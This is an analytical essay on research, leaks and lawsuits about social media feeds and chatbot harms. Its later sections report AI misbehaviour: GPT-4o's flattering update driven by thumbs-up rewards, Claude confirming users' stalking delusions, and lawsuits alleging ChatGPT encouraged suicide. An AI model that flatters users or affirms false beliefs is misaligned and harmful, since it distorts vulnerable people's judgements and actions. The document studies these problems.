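In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Because 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

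Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved an index of users' political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also used X more.

Switching the algorithm off did not shift opinions back. A full reversal would have moved the index 0.12 SD in a liberal direction, but it moved 0.02 SD in a conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. This half of the experiment had more than 3,700 participants, enough to rule out a full reversal. If the researchers had only tested switching the algorithm off, as the Meta team did, they would have found no political effect.

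Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain much of this. The algorithmic feed showed users 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows, so those activists' posts still appear after the user turns the algorithm off.

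A few new accounts can change a chronological feed a great deal. Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm leads her to add five activists who each post eight times a day. If she then returns to the chronological feed, half of its posts will come from those five activists.

The researchers found signs of this in a small subset of participants who let a browser extension record their feeds. They compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with those of people who had stayed off it. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher in the first group. But followed accounts may explain only part of the result, because most people did not start following conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%.

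The difference between switching on and switching off might also arise because the two groups contained different kinds of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The result held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, and people who go looking for a setting may react differently from people who accept the default. The estimate for switching on also comes from only about 1,200 participants, and the effect may be specific to X's algorithm in 2023.

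Affective polarization did not move in either direction. People changed their views on particular issues without becoming any colder towards the other party.

### Six months of different rankings

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. Two favoured posts in which a classifier detected compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties, and the fifth added posts from 95 credible news organisations.

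All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. Two were statistically significant on their own, those for the ranking that also pushed down insults and outrage (0.042 SD) and the ranking that added news (0.044 SD). People in the treated groups felt warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on support for partisan violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve, even among those who got extra news.

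Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day, and time on X rose by about 19. A company would lose little if the effects were the same on phones, where the extension didn't work.

The evidence has weak points. Three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers had named in advance changed significantly. If the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance that at least one of ten would pass the usual 5% threshold is about 40%. A fluke is less likely because the five rankings agreed and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

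The six-month effect on the thermometer (1.5 degrees) was no larger than the effect Piccardi and colleagues found after a week (2.1 degrees), though the two studies used different rankings and slightly different measures. If people's feelings had kept changing by 2 degrees a week, they would have shifted by more than 50 degrees in six months. This kind of effect seems to arrive quickly and then level off, so a short experiment should be able to detect it.

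### From fieldwork to publication

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of treatment | Effect on affective polarization | Fieldwork ended | Results public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | 3 months | None detected | December 2020 | July 2023 | 31 months |
| Companion experiment on reshares | No reshared posts | 3 months | None detected | December 2020 | July 2023 | 31 months |
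| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | None detected | December 2020 | July 2023 | 31 months |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | No political advertisements | 6 weeks | None detected | November 2020 | 2025 | Over 4 years |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |
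| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees each way | August 2024 | 2024 (preprint) | At most 4 months |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | 0.03 SD lower | February 2025 | March 2026 (preprint) | 13 months |

In every case, publication took longer than the treatment. Piccardi and colleagues released a preprint within about four months, so a long wait is not inherent in this kind of research, though *Science* did not publish the paper until 2025. Gauthier and colleagues took about 15 months to submit their paper, and review and production took another 14. A month before it appeared, X released code for a newer ranking system, so the published estimate may apply to a feed that no longer exists.

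### YouTube and radicalization

One of the best-known accusations against a recommender is that YouTube's gradually led viewers from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Researchers can check this with browsing logs, which show whether people reached extreme videos through recommendations or by other routes, such as searches and subscriptions. They can also control the recommendations people get and see whether their opinions change. According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of one viewpoint. Liu and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Stray and colleagues class that paper with studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not apply to everyday use.

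Neither method deals well with feedback over several years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use YouTube as an example of a recommender that gradually changes what its users want. By the time researchers examine a viewer's browsing log, he may be searching for extreme videos himself because of recommendations he followed long before.

Experiments that measure average effects can also miss rare ones. If recommendations radicalized one viewer in 10,000, an experiment with 5,000 people in each group would probably not include any cases, yet there would be 10,000 cases among 100 million viewers. The evidence counts against the claim that YouTube commonly radicalizes ordinary viewers, but it is much weaker on whether the site radicalizes a very small number.

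### Effects that pass between people

All the feed experiments in the table assigned feeds to people individually. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this design can't show what a feed does to a whole society, partly because of spillover. In the chronological-feed experiment, the participants' friends still had the ranked feed. If a friend reshared a post from that feed, it could appear in a participant's chronological feed. Participants therefore still saw some of the algorithm's choices, which made the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

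Changing what one person sees also affects other people. In the Facebook voting experiment, the total effect was 5.7 times the direct effect (340,000 extra votes against 60,000). If the same ratio applied to polarization, changing the feed for everyone would increase the reduction that Stray and colleagues measured from 0.027 SD to about 0.15 SD, around a seventh of the historical growth of 1.1 SD.

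But the ratio for polarization is probably lower, because the voting message let people tell their friends that they had voted, which made it well suited to spreading. And if a calmer feed doesn't change how a user feels, she has no change to pass on to her friends. The null results from Meta are equally compatible with no direct effect and with a direct effect of, say, 0.015 SD, which would be too small to detect but would grow to 0.085 SD with the voting ratio.

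Some collective effects don't depend on a reader's own feed. Suppose politicians write angrier posts because Facebook's ranking favors posts that get comments. People with a chronological feed see those posts too, so an experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds doesn't measure this effect, and neither would a company's A/B test. Yet a change in what politicians and publishers post could easily matter more than the order in which one reader sees the posts.

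### How much of the null results this explains

Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues also assigned individuals to altered feeds while their friends kept the ordinary one, yet both studies found effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that spillover was less of a problem in Piccardi's experiment because the extension acted on posts regardless of who had shared them. Spillover is a reasonable explanation for why a chronological feed might do little. For the like-minded experiment, the simpler explanation is that the treatment removed very few hostile posts.

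Hysteresis explains the results on opinions better than the results on hostility. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the X experiment as evidence that effects on both political opinions and polarization are probably asymmetric, but it supports this only for opinions. Affective polarization did not change when people switched the algorithm on, so switching it off had no increase to reverse. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, feelings towards the other party moved by about the same amount in both directions. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their treatment depended on how many years people had been on Facebook.

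Another possible explanation is that broad attitudes hardly respond to anything. *What can we learn from the first studies*, an article in Tech Policy Press, takes this view and recommends asking about specific experiences instead. It cites an internal Facebook study in which large ranking changes had no measurable effect on well-being. Stray and colleagues asked both kinds of question, but their index of experiences moved only slightly more than polarization did (0.038 SD compared with 0.027), which gives this explanation little support.

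Critics could use spillover, like hysteresis, to explain away any null result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues generally expect experiments on individuals to underestimate effects, but they accept that feedback can also dampen or even reverse an effect. The effect on society could then be smaller than the experiment's estimate.

Researchers could test the claim by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed. If effects spread between people, a ranking change should have a larger effect when a person's friends get it too. If such trials were large enough and still found nothing, the argument from spillover would be much weaker. Comparing Facebook's college launch with the deactivation trial showed no sign that other people's use had a large extra effect on depression. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, social media companies have known about spillover for decades and have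 developed group designs to test their own product features, but the academics who worked with Meta assigned people individually.

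## Company research and court cases

Social media companies hold the logs and can run experiments that outsiders can't, so they may have learned about harms years before anyone else. Most of what the public knows about their research comes from a leak in 2021 and from lawsuits since then.

### Warnings about the 2018 ranking change

Before Frances Haugen left Facebook in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, US regulators and Congress, and the Journal began publishing stories based on them that September. Facebook renamed itself Meta the next month.

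Hagey and Horwitz used the documents to trace how employees reacted to the 2018 ranking change. By April 2019, political parties in Europe had told staff that the new feed rewarded attacks on opponents. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and blamed the ranking change. This is only the party's own estimate, but it describes the kind of effect that experiments on individual feeds miss.

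Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg accepted one for civic and health posts in spring 2020 but resisted extending it to other subjects if that would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The surveys that Boxell and colleagues analysed support this claim, though the ranking could still have made parties more negative after 2018.

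### Instagram's research on teenage girls

Another Journal story, by Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, described Instagram's research on teenagers. The company's researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." They also found that among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram.

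Meta then published two of the slide decks with its own notes. One was based on conversations with 40 teenagers and a survey of about 2,500 more in the United States and Britain. The other was based on a survey of more than 22,000 Instagram users in several countries.

Meta replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who said they already felt bad about their bodies. If half of all girls felt that way, the figure would be one in six of all girls. Most of the girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram had helped or made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Meta added that only about 1% of all teenagers surveyed reported suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

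Meta was right about what the figures meant, but 1% of ten million teenagers would still be 100,000 people. A bigger weakness is that all these figures, including the reassuring ones, depend on teenagers judging what caused their own feelings. A girl might blame Instagram for unhappiness that began at school, or credit it with easing loneliness that it had helped to cause. Meta's researchers had a strong reason to look further, but they had not measured Instagram's effect on teenagers.

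### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's scientists began measuring effects more directly. In a study code-named Project Mercury, they and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. The study became public in November 2025 through an unredacted court filing by lawyers for US school districts.

Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then cancelled further work and attributed the findings to negative news coverage of the company, although staff privately told a senior executive that the findings were valid. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also say that Meta later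 told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the work a "pilot" within a larger project, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026). He said it had shown only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

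Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation trial, because nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it. Researchers can partly address this problem by asking participants beforehand what they expect and checking whether those who expect no benefit also improve. The objection was therefore a better reason to redesign the study than to abandon it. Outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was, because most of the underlying documents are still not public.

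The decision to stop the study probably kept less from the public than the tobacco comparison implies. By January 2019, Allcott and colleagues had shown that people felt slightly better after a few weeks off Facebook. The plaintiffs describe Mercury's results for Facebook users in general, so the study may not have contradicted what Meta told Congress about teenage girls. A larger loss may be the trials with teenagers that Meta could have run next, which outsiders would have found much harder to organise.

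Documents made public in October 2026 support the view that Meta did not want that research. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the company rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt.

### The case of K.G.M.

The first lawsuit of this kind to reach a jury came from a young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. She said that using YouTube and Instagram from childhood had become an addiction and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

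On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. Jurors awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation. They also found "malice, oppression or fraud" and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million.

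The ages below come from the case, and the years before 2019 are estimates from her age at the verdict.

| Year | Her age | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | 6 | Starts using YouTube |
| About 2015 | 9 | Starts using Instagram, whose minimum age is 13 |
| 2019 | 13 or 14 | Sees a therapist who later testifies |
| 2023 | About 17 | Files the lawsuit |
| 2026 | 20 | Wins the verdict |

The verdict came about 14 years after she started using YouTube and 11 years after she started using Instagram. The lawsuit took only about three of those years.

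The products also changed over that time. Instagram showed posts newest first until 2016, so she probably spent her first months there without engagement ranking. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and beauty filters. They had a legal reason to do so, because Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury could find the apps' design negligent without deciding whether the weights in their ranking formulas had harmed her. Families suing chatbot makers have since made similar arguments about design.

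Meta and YouTube argued that her family history, learning disabilities and difficulties at home and school mattered more, and that she had turned to the apps to cope. Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Victoria Burke, the therapist who treated her in 2019, testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". Both accounts could be partly true, since an unhappy person may turn to an app to cope and feel worse after using it.

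Both companies asked for a new trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June and let the verdict stand. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July. The appeals were still unresolved in November.

### What a verdict about one person establishes

To win a civil claim in California, a plaintiff must convince at least nine of twelve jurors that it is more likely true than not. Punitive damages require stronger proof. The jury in K.G.M.'s case took nine days to decide and was not unanimous.

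ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that jurors found the companies' negligence to be a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's harm. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

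A finding like this is consistent with many different effects on the population. For example, the jury in K.G.M.'s case could be right even if Instagram helped as many teenagers as it hurt. The court had also chosen her case from thousands as a test case, so it may not be typical of the other lawsuits, let alone of teenagers in general.

Diffuse harms create the opposite problem, since many people may be worse off even though none of them could win in court. Suppose 10 of every 100 light users become depressed, and 20 of every 100 otherwise similar heavy users do. If heavy use causes the whole difference and protects nobody from depression, it accounts for 10 of those 20 cases, so there is a 50% chance that it caused any one heavy user's depression. Under the same assumptions, the ratio of 2.65 that Kelly and colleagues found for British girls would give a 62% chance.

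But if a feed raises everyone's depression score by 0.05 SD, 25,600 people per million are above the threshold for illness, about 2,800 of them (11%) because of the feed. An 11% chance that the feed made a given person ill is far below "more likely than not", so all 25,600 could sue and lose, including the 2,800 it did make ill. Jurors also hear evidence about the particular person, such as a therapist's notes, which may make a case stronger or weaker than the average suggests.

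### New Mexico's two rulings

On 24 March, the day before K.G.M.'s verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay the state of New Mexico $375 million. Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the state had sued under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young users, including sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health.

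Jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The total penalty depends on the number of violations, so it doesn't measure how much harm Meta did. The outcome of a deception case can also depend more on whether the company disclosed a risk than on how large the risk was.

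Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on 6 August, without a jury, that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people. He also ordered it to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and to hide public "like" counts on their posts. Meta said it would appeal against both decisions.

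Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the judge agreed Meta had created addictive algorithms. But he concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay.

In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, in a separate case about privacy and content moderation, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

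### Settlements after the first verdicts

Other states got Meta to change its ranking through a settlement. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the first four went to trial in August 2026. In the second week of the trial, Meta settled with nearly every state. It denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida rejected the deal as too small.

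Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Young users will also be able to choose a feed without personalised ranking. An independent auditor will have broad access to company information and can report to the states. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour.

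California's attorney general said Meta would make the changes within months. Orben's trial in Bradford is testing similar limits, but its first results are not due until 2027. Meta may therefore introduce these limits for millions of teenagers before anyone has good evidence on whether they help.

The individual lawsuits in Los Angeles did not produce a second verdict. The next plaintiff settled with three of the companies and dropped her remaining claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial together. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun. Snap settled with both teenagers on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg estimate that about 9,800 injury cases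 are still pending.

The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. In November, YouTube reached an agreement in principle to pay about $3 billion to thousands of districts, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims*. A majority of the districts still need to sign the agreement.

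When companies settle, no jury decides whether they caused the harm. They also avoid having executives testify and internal documents come out in court, as HeadTopics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta* points out. Meta settled with the states a day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg did. The lawsuits led Meta to change its products sooner, but the settlements may have kept some evidence from researchers.

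### Late knowledge and late action

A company can be slow to discover a harm, disclose it or correct it. These delays look the same to the public, but they have different remedies.

| Subject | Product or change introduced | Early internal evidence | Internal evidence public | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | September 2021 | Partial correction in spring 2020 |
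| Instagram and girls' body image | 2010 | 2019 | September 2021 | Ban on cosmetic-surgery filters and displayed "like" counts for minors, agreed in August 2026 |
| Facebook and users' mood (Project Mercury) | 2004 | 2020 | November 2025 | Stopped the study |

Facebook's staff had warning signs about the 2018 ranking within months, and most of the delay in correcting it came afterwards. Better academic studies would have done little to speed up the correction unless they had put enough pressure on the company to act. The research on that slide came nine years after Instagram's launch, so learning about the problem took longer than disclosing it.

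A company can also delay learning about the harm it causes. Staff need permission and data to study a harm, and lawyers may later use the staff's findings against the company. In Tennessee's trial against Meta, a former Facebook safety executive testified that the company's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and suffered from a lack of data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

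A senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research, because a famous leak had shown that people would misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). He had some grounds, since many people repeated the one-in-three figure without explaining which girls it covered. But if Meta had published the survey in 2019 with its questions and sample sizes, outsiders could have corrected that mistake and started better studies two years earlier.

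The companies may still have known less than their critics assume. Neither the Instagram surveys nor the reported part of Project Mercury followed teenagers for years, so Meta's researchers may have been almost as uncertain as everyone else about whether growing up with a ranked feed causes lasting harm.

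## Records from deployed language models

A chatbot's logs contain the conversation itself, often including what users say about their health, relationships and state of mind, while researchers studying a feed have to infer such things from clicks and viewing times. Companies that run chatbots can therefore spot some faults much sooner than Facebook could. In the best-documented case, OpenAI removed a bad ChatGPT update within a week of releasing it.

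### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of earlier chats, and included fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

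Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w for the candid reply and 0.5 + 0.9w for the flattering one, so training favours flattery when w exceeds 0.75. These numbers are invented, and neither account gives the real weights.

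Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked its expert testers to look for it, but some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and released the model.

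The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, one person wrote that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday OpenAI accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

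This loop was short because the fault was easy to see and undo. Anyone could recognise absurd praise in a single reply, without a comparison group. The change was also sudden, so users could remember how the model had behaved the week before. And OpenAI still had the version they had been using until then.

A gradual change would have been harder to catch. If OpenAI had added the same amount of flattery in ten small steps, users might not have noticed any single step, and each might have done well in the A/B tests. Staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before April. Restoring the earlier version could remove only the flattery that the update had added.

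OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and would block a launch if testers had a bad impression of the model, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up but takes longer to measure.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental health problems. The last two columns of the table show how often an automated grader judged replies acceptable in OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations.

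| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

These shares are small, but OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.8 million people a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* got 1.2 million by applying the same share to the 800 million weekly users of October 2025, so the increase comes entirely from growth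 in users. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares, and both its models and its users have changed since, so the real number could be well above or below 1.8 million. The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign.

Rare conditions are hard to count even with a good classifier. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The measured share would be 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it gives no error rates.

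Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress, because people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot for help. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of the respondents, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those users, 63% had told nobody about it, so parents and doctors would often have no reason to connect a change in a young person with a chatbot. Among the same users, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, although the researchers note that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

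The last two columns show an improvement in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI also checked this by asking psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which is only moderately good, since two people choosing between two labels at random would agree half the time. OpenAI published nothing on whether better replies led to fewer suicide attempts.

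A year later OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. They spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI also said that nearly half of the teenagers stopped within five minutes of seeing a reminder to take a break. But many conversations would have ended by then anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group of users.

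### Conversations that could mislead Claude's users

The most detailed public study of chatbot logs is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and two outside research institutions. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, a user might let Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person, or a user might send an ex-partner a message that Claude had written word for word. The researchers measured potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript seldom reveals what the user really values.

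The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Software grouped and summarised the results so that the team could study patterns without viewing anyone's raw conversation.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" in response to claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking the user. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use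 Claude for, and it would rise if programmers stopped using Claude, even if Claude treated everyone else the same.

The study also found signs that some of these distortions had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, the user seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, and the summaries include "it wasn't me" as an expression of this regret.

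Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably too low, since people who later regret something may never return to the conversation to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would raise the figures. The grading model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones.

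The 0.076% for Claude is a share of conversations and mostly measures how the chatbot behaved, while OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is a share of users and measures their symptoms. Readers can't tell from either figure which company's product is safer.

Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited time but stores those that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for longer, so the researchers used more than 500,000 rated conversations to look for a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase continued gradually for months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

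The rates could have risen because other kinds of complaints fell, even if Claude treats people the same way as before. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 others are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates the complaints about code, the share of worrying conversations rises from 5% to 8.3%. This can't be the whole explanation, because rates also rose within personal topics. But the people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

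The ratings also help explain why a developer might not notice the harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which they regretted an action got lower ratings than average. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm that the user has recognised, but a user who now believes in a conspiracy may rate the conversation highly.

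The team then tested whether Anthropic's own training signal would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that a standard preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same, whereas the raw ratings would suggest an increase. Even so, more training on this signal would not have corrected the problem.

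### What happened to the user afterwards

Transcripts can show what a chatbot said, when it said it and roughly how often it says similar things, but not what happens after the user stops typing. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so if a woman asked about leaving her husband in March and described the divorce in a new chat in June, their method could not connect the two. A company could link conversations from the same account, which would clearly reduce privacy, but it would still know only what she chose to tell the chatbot.

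Researchers also can't tell from logs what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT, and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. That is 108,000 deaths a year. If using ChatGPT raised everyone's risk by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, about 1,080 fewer would. In either case, OpenAI could find distressing conversations before many of the deaths, but couldn't tell from them whether ChatGPT had raised or lowered the risk. Estimating the effect requires a comparison group, which is why researchers have also run randomized studies of chatbot use.

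### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Lawsuits connect transcripts of conversations with a model to what happened afterward. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and attributed any harm to his misuse of the product. Another suit concerns a man with a worsening mental illness who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Four more wrongful-death suits followed that November.

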